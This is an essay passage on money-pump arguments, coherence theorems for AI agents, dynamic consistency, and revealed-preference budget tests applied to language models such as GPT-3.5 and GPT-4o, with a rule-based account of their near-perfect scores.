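2. Pay 2 and keep A.
3. Swap A for B at no charge.
4. Swap A for B and pay 1.

At the fourth node the agent might choose either A or B−1. Refusing at the third node could therefore lead to B−1, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so it would take B. At the second node the agent is therefore effectively choosing between A−2 and B, and it might choose either. Refusing at the first node could then lead to A−2, which is worse than A−1, and could not lead to anything better than A−1, so the agent pays 1 to keep its egg.

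Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent with this policy can safely refuse the first offer. If it has refused to pay 1 for A, it will not later pay 2 for A, and if it turned down B when it was free, it will not later pay for B.

Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces a choice between B and C. The policy would make it act against its preferences if it preferred B to C but had to take C because B was worse than A. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. An agent that foresaw that both later options were worse than A would have chosen A at the first node.

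*Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a related approach, in which an agent follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. Gustafsson accepts that this would block his pump if rationality required it, but he can't see what would be irrational about deviating when the agent has no preference either way. Even if he's right, an agent can follow this policy without being rationally required to.

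Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a formal rule for how an agent with preferential gaps chooses among whole plans. The rule is meant to ensure that the agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. In the discussion of the paper, a critic objected that once such an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that an agent's choice of B from a menu of A, B and an improved A doesn't prove that it prefers B, because it may pick the improved A next time.

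### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley's policy is part of a broader argument about AI. For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety had cited "coherence theorems", which were supposed to prove that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The writers inferred that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility, since such systems would presumably avoid dominated strategies.

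Thornley went through the theorems and found none that proves this. The best known, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences are complete, transitive, independent and continuous, but it doesn't cover losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem does link expected utility to avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

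Money-pump arguments connect preferences to losses more directly, but they aren't theorems, because they rest on assumptions such as separability, which an AI system might not satisfy. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms presuppose completeness, so they lose support if the argument for completeness fails. He describes the argument for continuity as only "almost" a money-pump argument.

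In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) takes a weaker position that doesn't need a theorem, treating coherence as a pressure on AI systems.

One critic called the title of *There are no coherence theorems* plainly wrong, because the theorems exist and concern a certain kind of coherence. Thornley answered that he was using the term as earlier authors had, and that he had no problem with the claim that some theorems are relevant to coherence, so that part of the dispute is mostly about words. The critic also thought completeness a reasonable assumption, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system that lacks it. Another commenter suggested a system that learns human values, including their gaps, and a system whose developers train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

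Thornley partly conceded a different objection, which concerns an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Offered a choice between A and C, the agent will sometimes take C. It will then pay a penny to trade up to B and another penny to trade up to A. It ends up two pennies poorer with A, which it could have had at the start. Thornley replied that an agent who knew the offers in advance would foresee this and choose A at once. But he added that he had become less convinced that advanced AI systems would know their trades in advance, and that the pump seems to work without this knowledge.

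The commenter then pointed out that the agent would behave oddly even with full knowledge. It would pay a penny to take A at the start, because A minus one penny is better than the A minus two pennies it expects to end up with if it takes C. Yet if the only offer were a free choice between A and C, it would sometimes take C, so it is in effect paying to have fewer options. Thornley was inclined to call this behavior irrational, but not a dominated strategy.

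His concession matters a good deal for shopping agents, because sellers seldom announce their future offers. An agent haggling over a snowboard doesn't know whether the same seller will offer a bicycle tomorrow. Even a sophisticated chooser then has no definite future offers to reason back from, and it may do no better than a myopic one.

### Whether AI systems will avoid exploitation

Developers work hard to make AI systems competent, and a system that sellers can pump seems less competent than one they can't. Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, doubts that this pressure will make AI systems completely immune. Inconsistent preferences cost an agent money only if somebody knows about them, wants to exploit them and is able to. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and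 Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences form a cycle like the coffee drinker's.

Making a system immune to money pumps also takes effort that developers could put into other improvements, such as better financial reasoning. Deciding exactly as expected utility theory prescribes can take an impossible amount of computation. Bales predicts only that AI systems will come closer to being unexploitable, mainly in situations that they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk.

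He also observes that most exploitation in real life doesn't depend on inconsistent preferences. Fraudsters lie, and some investors make money by knowing more than the people they trade with. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can lose money to either. A high consistency score therefore doesn't guarantee safety in trade generally, though these losses are not money pumps by definition.

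It can also be hard to decide what counts as a loss. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. An observer can still describe this agent as maximising utility by supposing that it values an apple at the third moment more than a carrot at the third moment, and similarly for the earlier swaps. Whether the agent wasted three pennies or paid for what it wanted depends on which outcomes the observer treats as the same. In a budget task, the experimenter decides this in advance by defining the goods. Someone measuring losses in trade also has to decide which outcomes count as the same.

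### Agents that a budget task cannot tell apart

In a budget task, the agent makes one choice from a full menu, so it does not need to foresee later offers or remember earlier ones. A myopic agent and a resolute one could therefore give identical answers to every question and receive the same low score, even though a seller could take three fees from the myopic agent and perhaps none from the resolute one.

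An agent with preferential gaps can score badly even if sellers cannot pump it. Suppose it prefers one bundle to another only when the first contains more of one good and no less of the other. It would then accept any bundle that uses up its budget. At the two pairs of prices in the earlier example, it might buy (20, 40) in one round and (40, 20) in the other, for an efficiency score of 0.8. If the experimenter asks each question separately, the agent has no record of what it turned down. In a series of trades it would have that record, and by following Thornley's policy it could avoid ending up with anything worse than what it had refused or given away.

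If the modest claim is true, the score should predict losses better among myopic agents than among agents with foresight, a good memory or a protective policy. A study that pooled all these agents might find only a weak relationship.

High scores can also mislead. Rabinowicz describes a married couple who own their property jointly but trade independently. In the letters used here, the wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. Neither has cyclic preferences. The wife swaps A for C, the husband swaps C for B, and the wife swaps B for A, so they end up with A again after paying three small fees. Both can see what is happening, but each trade still makes sense to the person making it. A company that let two shopping agents spend from the same account could lose money in the same way, even if each agent had a perfect score.

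## Dynamic consistency, which one-shot tests do not check

The married couple lose money because two people with different preferences take turns trading. A single agent can lose money in the same way if its preferences change over time. An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out its plans when it has learned nothing relevant since making them. Budget choices made in one sitting include no earlier plan to compare with later behavior, so a score computed from them can't measure dynamic consistency.

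### Paying to switch and paying to switch back

Suppose an agent values a reward of x that is d days away at x/(1 + d). On day 0 it holds a claim to 100 on day 30, which it values at 100/31, or about 3.23. A trader offers to exchange this for a claim to 110 on day 31, which the agent values at 110/32, or about 3.44. The agent will pay up to 0.21 for the exchange. On day 30, it values an immediate 100 at 100 and the 110, which is still a day away, at only 55. It will now pay up to 45 to switch back. After both trades, it has the original 100 minus the two fees.

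The trader doesn't have to wait until day 30, because the agent values both claims at 10 on day 21 and will pay something to return to the 100 after that. A sophisticated chooser would foresee this and refuse the first exchange, and a resolute one would refuse the second, so only a myopic chooser would pay twice.

Impatience alone doesn't cause the problem. A second agent that halves a reward's value for every day of delay is far less patient over a month than the first agent. But because its daily discount rate never changes, it prefers 100 to 110 a day later however far off both rewards are, so it never pays money to switch. Economists call this exponential discounting. The first agent discounts hyperbolically, which means that an extra day matters less to it when the reward is far away.

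### Stationarity, time invariance and consistency

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- **Stationarity:** at any one moment, the agent's ranking of two payments depends on their sizes and the gap between their dates, but not on how far away they are.
- **Time invariance:** the agent ranks payments by how far away they are, in the same way on whatever date it makes the comparison.
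- **Time consistency:** the agent's ranking of two payments with fixed dates doesn't change as the dates approach. For payments like these, this is dynamic consistency.

Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, suppose a stationary and time-invariant agent prefers, on day 0, 110 on day 31 to 100 on day 30. By time invariance, on day 30 it prefers 110 on day 61 to 100 on day 60. By stationarity, still on day 30, it also prefers 110 on day 31 to 100 on day 30, as it did on day 0.

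The hyperbolic agent is time invariant, because it applies the same formula every day. It isn't stationary, because on day 0 it prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow, but prefers the 110 when both payments are a month away. It therefore can't be time consistent.

Failing stationarity is not always a fault. A student may prefer 110 tomorrow to 100 today, but prefer 100 on day 30 to 110 on day 31 because they need cash for a trip on day 30. If the student still prefers the 100 when day 30 comes, they have not changed plans. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity.

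Halevy's experiment shows how often people give stationary answers without being dynamically consistent, or the reverse. First-year students at the University of British Columbia chose between 100 dollars immediately and sums from 99 to 110 dollars a week later, and between the same amounts in four and five weeks. Four weeks later, they made the second comparison again, with the 100 dollars now immediate. Of 117 students, 66 gave stationary answers in the first session, but 25 of these changed their minds four weeks later. The other 51 gave non-stationary answers, and 15 of them kept to those answers. Judging consistency from the first session alone would therefore have misclassified 40 students, about a third.

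Some students may have had a good reason to change their answers, such as running out of cash since the first session. But when Halevy excluded those who took the immediate money in every question on a list, which suggests a shortage of cash, 15 of the remaining 53 students with stationary answers were still inconsistent.

### Why "today or in one month" cannot reveal a reversal

The hyperbolic agent would score 1, the maximum, on the GPT-3.5 task about money today and money in a month. It values a dollar today at 1 and a dollar in 30 days at 1/31, so in every round it maximises the money today plus 1/31 of the money in a month. That is a stable utility function, so its choices satisfy GARP. It would give the same answers if it took the task a month later, because the payments would still be zero and 30 days away.

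A language model starts each fresh context with no record of an earlier plan, and unless the prompt gives a date, "today" means the moment of the question. Each fresh context is therefore day 0 again, so testing a model in a thousand of them would measure its preferences at only one date.

To find the reversal, a researcher has to keep the payment dates fixed and change the date on which the agent chooses. Suppose that on day 0 the agent has a budget of 110, and a dollar paid on day 30 costs 1.05 while a dollar paid on day 31 costs 1. It buys 110 dollars for day 31, although 100 dollars for day 30 would have cost only 105. On day 30, it has a budget of 120, and the prices are 1.2 and 1. It now buys 100 dollars for day 30, although 110 dollars for day 31 would have cost only 110. Each choice is consistent with the agent's other choices on the same date, but the two together violate GARP.

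Even then, the efficiency score for the pair is 105/110, or about 0.95, which meets Varian's informal threshold, although the agent would pay 45 to undo its own trade. Other prices would give a lower score, but the researcher would have to choose them with the reversal in mind.

Revealed preference methods can be adapted to test dynamic consistency. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, derive conditions under which an agent whose tastes change still follows a plan without ever revising it, along with Afriat-style tests.

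### The same reversal under risk

An agent may also abandon a plan when part of the uncertainty resolves. The independence axiom of expected utility theory requires a preference between two lotteries to depend only on where they differ. If an agent prefers 30 for certain to an 80 percent chance of 40, it should also prefer a one-in-four chance of receiving the 30 to a one-in-four chance of playing the 80 percent gamble.

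Suppose an agent values a chance p of winning x at x × p/(2 − p). It values 30 for certain at 30 and an 80 percent chance of 40 at about 26.7, so it prefers the certain 30. If both chances are divided by four, it values the 25 percent chance of 30 at about 4.29 and the 20 percent chance of 40 at about 4.44, so it now prefers the chance of 40. This reversal violates independence, because both chances shrank by the same factor.

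A trader can exploit this. The agent starts with a ticket that pays 30 on Tuesday if a draw on Monday succeeds, which has a one-in-four chance. Before the draw, the agent pays the trader 0.1 to swap it for a ticket that depends on the same draw but then gives an 80 percent chance of 40. If the draw fails, both tickets are worthless. If it succeeds, the agent now prefers the certain 30 and pays 3 to switch back. The agent ends up with what its first ticket would have given it, minus 0.1 if the draw fails or 3.1 if it succeeds. Like the other pumps, this one works only if the agent ignores how it reached its current choice.

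This agent, too, would get a perfect score on a budget task. With two equally likely assets, its formula puts a weight of one third on the better outcome and two thirds on the worse one. It buys equal payouts unless one asset costs more than twice as much as the other per dollar of payout, in which case it buys only the cheaper one. These choices maximise an increasing, continuous utility function, so they satisfy GARP. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) gives a similar example of choices that satisfy GARP and also fit a cautious agent that judges each option by the least favourable of several possible probabilities.

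### A stricter test that nobody seems to have run on models

In *Savage in the Market*, Echenique and Saito (2015) devised a test for subjective expected utility, in which the agent has one set of beliefs about how likely each state of the world is and one utility function for money. They assume that the agent doesn't seek risk, and they call the condition they test the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility (SARSEU).

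Suppose the agent can buy rain claims, which each pay 1 if it rains, and dry claims, which each pay 1 if it stays dry. In the first round, both cost 1, and the agent spends 100 on 60 rain claims and 40 dry claims. In the second, the price of rain claims falls to 0.8, and the agent spends 100 on 50 rain claims and 60 dry claims. The second bundle would have cost 110 in the first round, so the choices satisfy GARP and the efficiency score is 1.

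These two purchases don't fit expected utility, though, because no single belief explains both. An agent that buys more rain claims when prices are equal must think rain at least as likely as dry weather, but if it buys more dry claims when rain claims are cheaper, it must think dry weather more likely.

The general axiom, SARSEU, extends this reasoning to any number of rounds and states. It applies to any list of pairs of unequal payouts in which each state and each round appears as often among the larger payouts as among the smaller ones. Each pair has a price ratio, which is the price of the claim with the larger payout divided by the price of the claim with the smaller one. The product of these ratios must be at most 1. Here the pairs are 60 if rain and 40 if dry in the first round, and 60 if dry and 50 if rain in the second. The product is (1/1) × (1/0.8) = 1.25, so the choices violate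 the axiom.

The requirement follows from how the agent divides its budget. If it buys some of every claim, then for each claim, the probability of the state times the marginal utility of the payout equals the price times the value of money in that round. Balancing the list makes the probabilities and the values of money cancel. One side is then a product of ratios of marginal utilities, none of which can exceed 1, because an extra dollar is worth no more to the agent when it already has more. Echenique and Saito prove that choices satisfy the axiom if and only if some belief and utility function of this kind fit them. A computer can check the axiom efficiently.

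Andrews turns this into a score. His version multiplies the larger payout in each pair by a number e between 0 and 1, and counts the pair only if the result still exceeds the smaller payout. The score is the largest e at which the choices pass. The weather example scores 50/60, or 0.83, compared with a perfect 1 on the usual test.

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, gave budget tasks without stated probabilities to students and to a general sample of Americans. Most satisfied GARP, but the vast majority failed the stricter standard of subjective expected utility. Only one subject who failed it passed when the test was relaxed to allow the cautious preferences described above.

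Andrews wrote in August 2026 that tests of this kind on language models "appear not to exist", and none seems to have come out by early December. Some work comes close. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) estimates how reliably a model picks the option with the highest expected utility, but it assumes that expected utility theory describes the choices correctly, and it notes that rival theories could organise the same choices differently. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* has models choose between two portfolios described by the average and spread of their returns, without budgets or states. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests the expected utility axioms directly, including independence. According to Andrews, it found widespread violations, and substantially better compliance when models used more reasoning tokens.

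Researchers could fill part of this gap without collecting new data. The risk version of the GPT-3.5 task already involves purchases across two states, and Echenique and Saito extend their axiom to known probabilities, so anyone with the original answers could test them against it. If the answers failed, a trader still might not be able to pump the model, since aversion to unknown odds can be reasonable and a resolute agent could stick to its plan. The discounting pump would remain possible even if they passed, because these tests also compare choices made at one time.

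### What discount curves say about models

The best-known evidence on how models value delayed money comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a wider study of model preferences. Models chose between 1,000 dollars now and sums from 500 to 30,000 dollars after one to 60 months. For each delay, the study estimated the sum that a model valued as much as 1,000 dollars now, then fitted curves to the results. A hyperbolic curve closely matched GPT-4o's answers and an exponential one did not. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale while the exponential fit got worse. The main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

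Mazeika and colleagues took this to mean that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But a model that applied the same hyperbolic curve on every date would sometimes reverse its plans, which could expose it to money pumps. The experiment couldn't observe a reversal, because every question came from a single point in time and offered money now as one of the options. Predicting a reversal requires assuming time invariance. That assumption seems fair for separate fresh contexts, but much less safe for an agent that can read its earlier decisions.

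A hyperbolic curve can also come from distrust. Halevy points out that money now is certain, while any later payment carries some risk. Someone who doubts they will be paid may discount the first month heavily and later months less. If the payer is still there a month later, they can carry out their original plan.

Studies disagree even about how impatient models are. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted the formula x/(1 + kd), the present value of a reward x after a delay d, where a larger k means more impatience. They found that the models of the time discounted more steeply than people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found values of k below 0.005, between an eighth and a third of the human figure. Reasoning before answering made one small model more biased towards the present and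 a somewhat larger one more patient.

A more patient agent would still reverse its preference. With d in days and k at 0.005, it takes 100 now over 110 in 30 days, because it values the later payment at about 96. If the 100 is more than 100 days away, it prefers to wait the extra 30 days for the 110. A trader could use the same scheme as with the first agent, but would need longer delays.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models respect a deadline. The models chose between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and only the first would arrive before the deadline. Several of the strongest models chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time, while Qwen3-4B, the small model at the centre of the study, did so about half the time. The test is a useful check on planning, but a model can pass it and still abandon its plans.

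### Twenty steps with a marshmallow

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) comes closer to testing how agents behave over time. It adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat at once or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either claimed a reward of 1, which ended the game, or waited. If it waited through all 20, it got 2. The study ran 84,540 trajectories across eight model families, mostly small or older models such as Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

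Agents claimed early in 17.6 percent of trajectories, and in 6.2 percent of trajectories they claimed at the first step. The study tracked the hazard rate, the chance that an agent claims at a given step if it has waited until then. The overall figures imply an average hazard of about 0.7 percent per step after the first. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini had low hazards throughout. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-3.1 made most of their early claims near the start, while the hazards for Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small rose again in the last six steps.

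The role in the prompt had the largest effect. Telling an agent it was a child multiplied the odds of claiming at a given step by 8.65 compared with an adult role, and a senior role multiplied them by 5.6. Agents told they craved marshmallows had nearly four times the odds of those with a neutral attitude. Requiring agents to question themselves before acting raised the odds by about 10 percent, and seeing what other agents did made no measurable difference. Nearly all agents waited until the end when the roles were removed.

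An agent that claims at the first step is either impatient or role-playing an impatient child. The claim can't be a reversal, because the agent has made no earlier choice.

Discounting by delay alone, whether exponential or hyperbolic, doesn't explain late claims. The reward of 1 is available immediately at every step, while the reward of 2 gets closer. If such an agent prefers to wait at the first step, it has even more reason to wait at the fifteenth. Yet 42 percent of the explanations for claims in the last six steps cited costs and benefits, which by then favoured waiting more than ever. Another 20 percent cited fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that the models were reproducing how people write about self-control.

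Randomness could account for some late claims, since a small chance of claiming at each step adds up over 20 steps. It is less likely to explain the late rise in claims by Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, which looks more like a preference that changed during the game. But the study doesn't describe asking agents for a plan at the start, and an agent that decided to wait 15 times in a row may never have intended to wait 20 times. Offering each agent a binding commitment at the first step, and comparing its answer with what it did when left free, would have helped show whether it abandoned a plan or never had one.

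## How language models score on budget tasks, and what produces the scores

Language models have scored close to 1 on budget tasks since the first study, in which Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on choices about risk, time, sharing with a stranger, and food. The model completed 100 separate runs of 25 rounds for each kind of choice, or 10,000 choices in all. It had no GARP violations in 95 of the runs on risk, 89 on time, 81 on sharing, and 92 on food. Its average scores ranged from 0.997 to 0.999.

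The researchers gave the same tasks to 347 Americans, whose average scores ranged from 0.963 to 0.985. Each person took one of three versions of the test, so the averages for the standard version come from about a third of them. Both the model and the people did far better than simulated subjects who chose at random, 99.9 percent of whom violated GARP. The study's figures imply that these simulated subjects scored about 0.72 on average. The model's lead over people was at most 0.036, which is small compared with the lead both had over random choice.

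The model also chose similarly across separate runs. Chen and colleagues built artificial subjects, each made up of 25 choices drawn at random from all the model's runs. Between 8 and 26 percent of these subjects violated GARP, depending on the kind of choice. When the researchers mixed people's choices in the same way, at least 95 percent of the artificial subjects violated it, because people have different tastes and their combined choices conflict. This suggests that the model followed much the same policy in each run, and that its consistency did not come only from seeing its earlier answers within a run.

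### The same budgets in other words

The standard wording gives the amount one point buys, for example 0.8 dollars from asset A and 0.2 dollars from asset B. Chen and colleagues also tried a reversed wording of the same budget, which gives the points needed for one dollar, here 1.25 for A and 5 for B. In a third version, the model picked from 11 options spread along the budget line, such as 72 dollars from A or 2 dollars from B.

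| Average score | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, standard wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, reversed wording | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, list of 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

With the reversed wording, the model's score for sharing is slightly below the average for random choosers. The model's scores fell by about 0.15 with the reversed wording and by about the same amount with the list. People's scores fell by only about 0.03 with the reversed wording and 0.01 with the list.

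GPT-3.5 could do the arithmetic that the reversed wording requires. When asked what 90 points would return at 1.25 points per dollar, it divided 90 by 1.25 and answered 72 dollars. It answered such comprehension questions correctly every time, but its choices were still erratic.

The study also measured how the model's mix of goods responded to relative prices. It used a rank correlation that is −1 when the agent always shifts towards a good as it gets cheaper. Under the standard wording, the correlations were between −0.95 and −0.99, stronger than the −0.67 to −0.83 for people. Under the reversed wording, they were −0.05 for risk, −0.12 for time and −0.50 for food. For sharing, the correlation was positive, at 0.27, so the model tended to give relatively more money to whichever person cost more to give to.

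### Newer models

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks on four later models. The two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored between 0.994 and 1.000. The other two, which are much smaller, did a little worse. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.980 on risk and 0.994 on sharing, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.953 and 0.968.

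They then changed the format so that the models chose from a list of 21 options. The large models still scored at least 0.994, but Llama's score on risk fell to 0.853 and Qwen's to 0.902. Putting all 25 rounds in one prompt, instead of asking them one at a time, lowered the smaller models' scores more. Qwen's score on risk fell from 0.980 to 0.739, and Llama's score on sharing fell from 0.968 to 0.756, while the large models scored at least 0.999. The weakness that GPT-3.5 showed with a list of options therefore seems to disappear in larger models.

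Wang and colleagues did not include the reversed wording among their main variations, so their results don't show whether newer models have also overcome that weakness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* gives some reason for doubt. It tests several models by a different method and finds that coherence about economic content is clearly distinct from invariance to economically irrelevant features.

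The evidence is mixed on whether giving a model a role changes its score. Andrews cites a 2025 study by S. Wen, which found that expert roles such as economist or biotechnology expert substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Wang and colleagues tried 14 roles, including several occupations, and found no significant effect on any of their four models. Chen and colleagues found no effect of age, sex, education or ethnicity either. Differences in the models and prompts may explain the conflicting results. The conflict makes the score harder to use as a certificate, because companies normally give their shopping agents a role.

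The newest model Wang and colleagues tested dates from March 2025, and there seem to be no comparable scores for the strongest models of late 2026. Those models would very probably do well on the standard version. But 1.000 is the maximum score, so the standard version can no longer rank the best models, and testing the modest claim requires agents whose scores differ.

### More than two goods

Most budget tests on language models have used two goods. Andrews points out this limit in the GPT-3.5 study and suggests that GARP may be a more demanding test in richer settings. However, *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of rounds, the share of all possible behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 100 percent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, so adding goods alone does not make the test harder.

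A simple case suggests why. Suppose each price is 1 or 2 with equal odds, drawn independently for each good in each round, and an agent spreads a budget of 100 at random over many goods. A unit of a good costs 1.5 on average, and a unit of money buys 0.75 units on average. The bundle from one round would cost about 100 × 1.5 × 0.75 = 112.5 at another round's prices. With so many goods, the actual cost is usually close to that average. The agent can almost never afford the bundle it bought in another round, so its choices reveal almost no preferences that could conflict.

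Using more rounds, with budgets that cross often, can restore the test's power. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) did this for moral questions. In each of 160 rounds, 39 models each chose one of 100 sets of answers, on a scale from 0 to 5, to five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. A constraint acted as a budget, so moving one answer in a given direction left less room to move the others. Moving one particular answer used up twice as much room as moving any of the other four by the same amount.

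The models' scores ranged from about 0.17 to 0.42. Seven models beat at least 95 percent of simulated random choosers, compared with about two expected by chance. The best were an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet. At least 95 percent of the random choosers matched or beat each of five other models. Three versions of GPT-3.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.29, and GPT-4o scored 0.33. None of these four could be distinguished from random choice.

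The design partly explains the low scores. Each list held a random sample of the possible answers, so it might have left out the one a model with firm moral views preferred. Some models also ignored the task and picked the first option every time, and one added that its answer was "just a random selection". But the simulated choosers faced the same lists, so the comparison with them is fair. A model family that scores above 0.99 on two-good budgets can therefore look random when the question has five dimensions and no obvious calculation.

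### If the scores reflected preferences

A model could score high on budget tasks with two goods for several reasons, the simplest being that it has stable preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the theory is difficult to apply here because it assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, while these experiments treat a prompt as the budget and generated text as the chosen bundle. If the theory does apply, the preferences inferred from the model's choices should make sense.

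Chen and colleagues estimated them by fitting a utility function that economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

U = [αx₁^ρ + (1 − α)x₂^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α measures how much the agent cares about the first good, and 0.5 means it cares about both equally. The curvature ρ measures how willing the agent is to replace one good with the other. At ρ = 1, the agent treats the goods as interchangeable and buys whichever gives more for the money after adjusting for the weights. At lower values, it prefers a more even mix. For risk and time, the researchers used a slightly different formula that ranks bundles in the same way. Depending on the task, the weight in the table applies to the better outcome, money today, oneself or meat.

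| Estimate | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, weight | 0.508 | 0.504 | 0.512 | 0.501 |
| GPT-3.5, curvature | 0.488 | 0.466 | 0.520 | 0.491 |
| People, weight | 0.618 | 0.513 | 0.735 | 0.583 |
| People, curvature | 0.335 | 0.981 | 0.330 | 0.386 |

The estimates for people depend on what they are choosing between. People care more about themselves than about a stranger, and they treat money at two dates as nearly interchangeable, which is sensible if they can save or borrow. GPT-3.5's estimates hardly depend on the goods. Interpreted as preferences, they describe an agent that values a stranger's income almost as much as its own, values a kilo of tomatoes as much as a kilo of meat, and trades off money at two dates the same way it trades off meat and tomatoes.

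The model's role also had almost no effect on the estimates. The estimated weight on money today was 0.505 when GPT-3.5 was told to act as a young child and 0.504 when it was told to act as an elderly person. In the marshmallow experiment, a child role multiplied an agent's odds of taking the early reward by more than eight. That experiment used other models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that GPT-3.5's answers to the budget questions had little to do with impatience.

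### A rule that always scores 1

A much simpler account fits these estimates, in which the agent splits its 100 points in proportion to how many units of each good one point buys. If one point buys M units of good A or N units of good B, A gets 100 × M/(M + N) points and B gets the rest. At rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the split is 80 and 20. The agent needs no opinion about A or B to do this. Chen and colleagues don't discuss this rule, but its implications follow from their formulas.

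Under the rule, the agent ends up with 100M²/(M + N) units of A and 100N²/(M + N) units of B. An agent that maximises √x₁ + √x₂, which ranks bundles as CES utility does with α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, chooses the same split. If it puts a points into A, its utility is √(Ma) + √(N(100 − a)). At the best split, moving a little more into either good gains nothing, so M/a = N/(100 − a), which rearranges to the proportional split, a/(100 − a) = M/N.

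The two agents make identical choices on every budget. Since one of them maximises a sensible utility function, the other must also always score 1. Fitting CES utility to the rule's choices would give a weight and a curvature of 0.5 each. GPT-3.5's fitted curvatures were 0.488, 0.466, 0.520 and 0.491.

The resulting allocations also match closely. At rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the rule puts 80 points into the first good, and the fitted functions put in 80 for risk, 78 for time, 83 for sharing and 79 for food. The contrast with people is clearest when a point is worth 0.2 dollars to oneself and 0.8 dollars to the stranger. The rule and the function fitted to GPT-3.5 both imply keeping 20 points, while the function fitted to people implies keeping 70.

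Still, the model didn't follow the rule exactly. The curvatures have standard errors between 0.002 and 0.004, so all four differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. The paper's appendix prints a few answers that the model gave, with reasons, to practice questions at rates of 0.8 and 0.2. It split the points 80 to 20 for sharing, 75 to 25 for time and 70 to 30 for food. For food, it said that meat was "more expensive", although a kilo of meat cost a quarter as much as a kilo of tomatoes. Because the split is close to the rule's and the reason contradicts the prices, the answer looks more like a numerical habit than a considered preference for meat.

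Many other crude rules would also score 1, such as splitting the points equally every time, putting everything into whichever good has the better rate, or rounding the proportional split to the nearest ten points. With two goods, any GARP violation includes a pair of rounds in which the agent could have bought each round's bundle in the other round. The two budget lines must then cross, and each choice must lie on the part of its line that falls inside the other budget, so the agent held relatively more of a good when that good was relatively more expensive. An agent that never does this can't violate GARP, and none of these rules ever does. A perfect score on two goods therefore shows that the agent responded to prices in an orderly way, but doesn't do much to explain why.

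### The rule and the reversed wording

The reversed wording can test whether GPT-3.5 splits its points in proportion to the numbers in the question, because it changes those numbers without changing the budget. If GPT-3.5 does split them this way, then at 1.25 points per dollar for A and 5 for B, it should put 20 points into A and 80 into B, getting 16 dollars from each. In general, it would give each good points in proportion to its price, so it would always buy equal quantities.

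This behaviour also fits a utility function, one that values a bundle by the smaller of its two quantities. So if the agent follows the rule exactly, the mix should stop responding to prices and the score should stay at 1. Rounding to the nearest ten points was harmless under the standard wording, but it can now cause large violations. Suppose a dollar costs 1.25 points from A and 7.14 from B. The exact split is about 14.9 to 85.1, which rounds to 10 and 90 and buys 8 dollars from A and 12.6 from B. With the prices swapped, the agent would buy 12.6 from A and 8 from B. Each bundle would have cost only about 73 points in the other round, so the pair scores 0.73.

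As predicted, the mix almost stopped responding to prices for risk and time, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.12. But the scores fell to about 0.9 for those tasks and to 0.698 for sharing, while the exact rule would have kept them at 1. Rounding might account for the smaller falls, but the average for sharing is lower than even the badly rounded pair above would score. The sample answers don't fit the rule either, with or without rounding. At 1.25 and 5 points per unit, the rule would have split the points 20 to 80 in every task, but the model split them 40 to 60 for time, kept all 100 for itself in sharing, and split them 80 to 20 in favour of meat.

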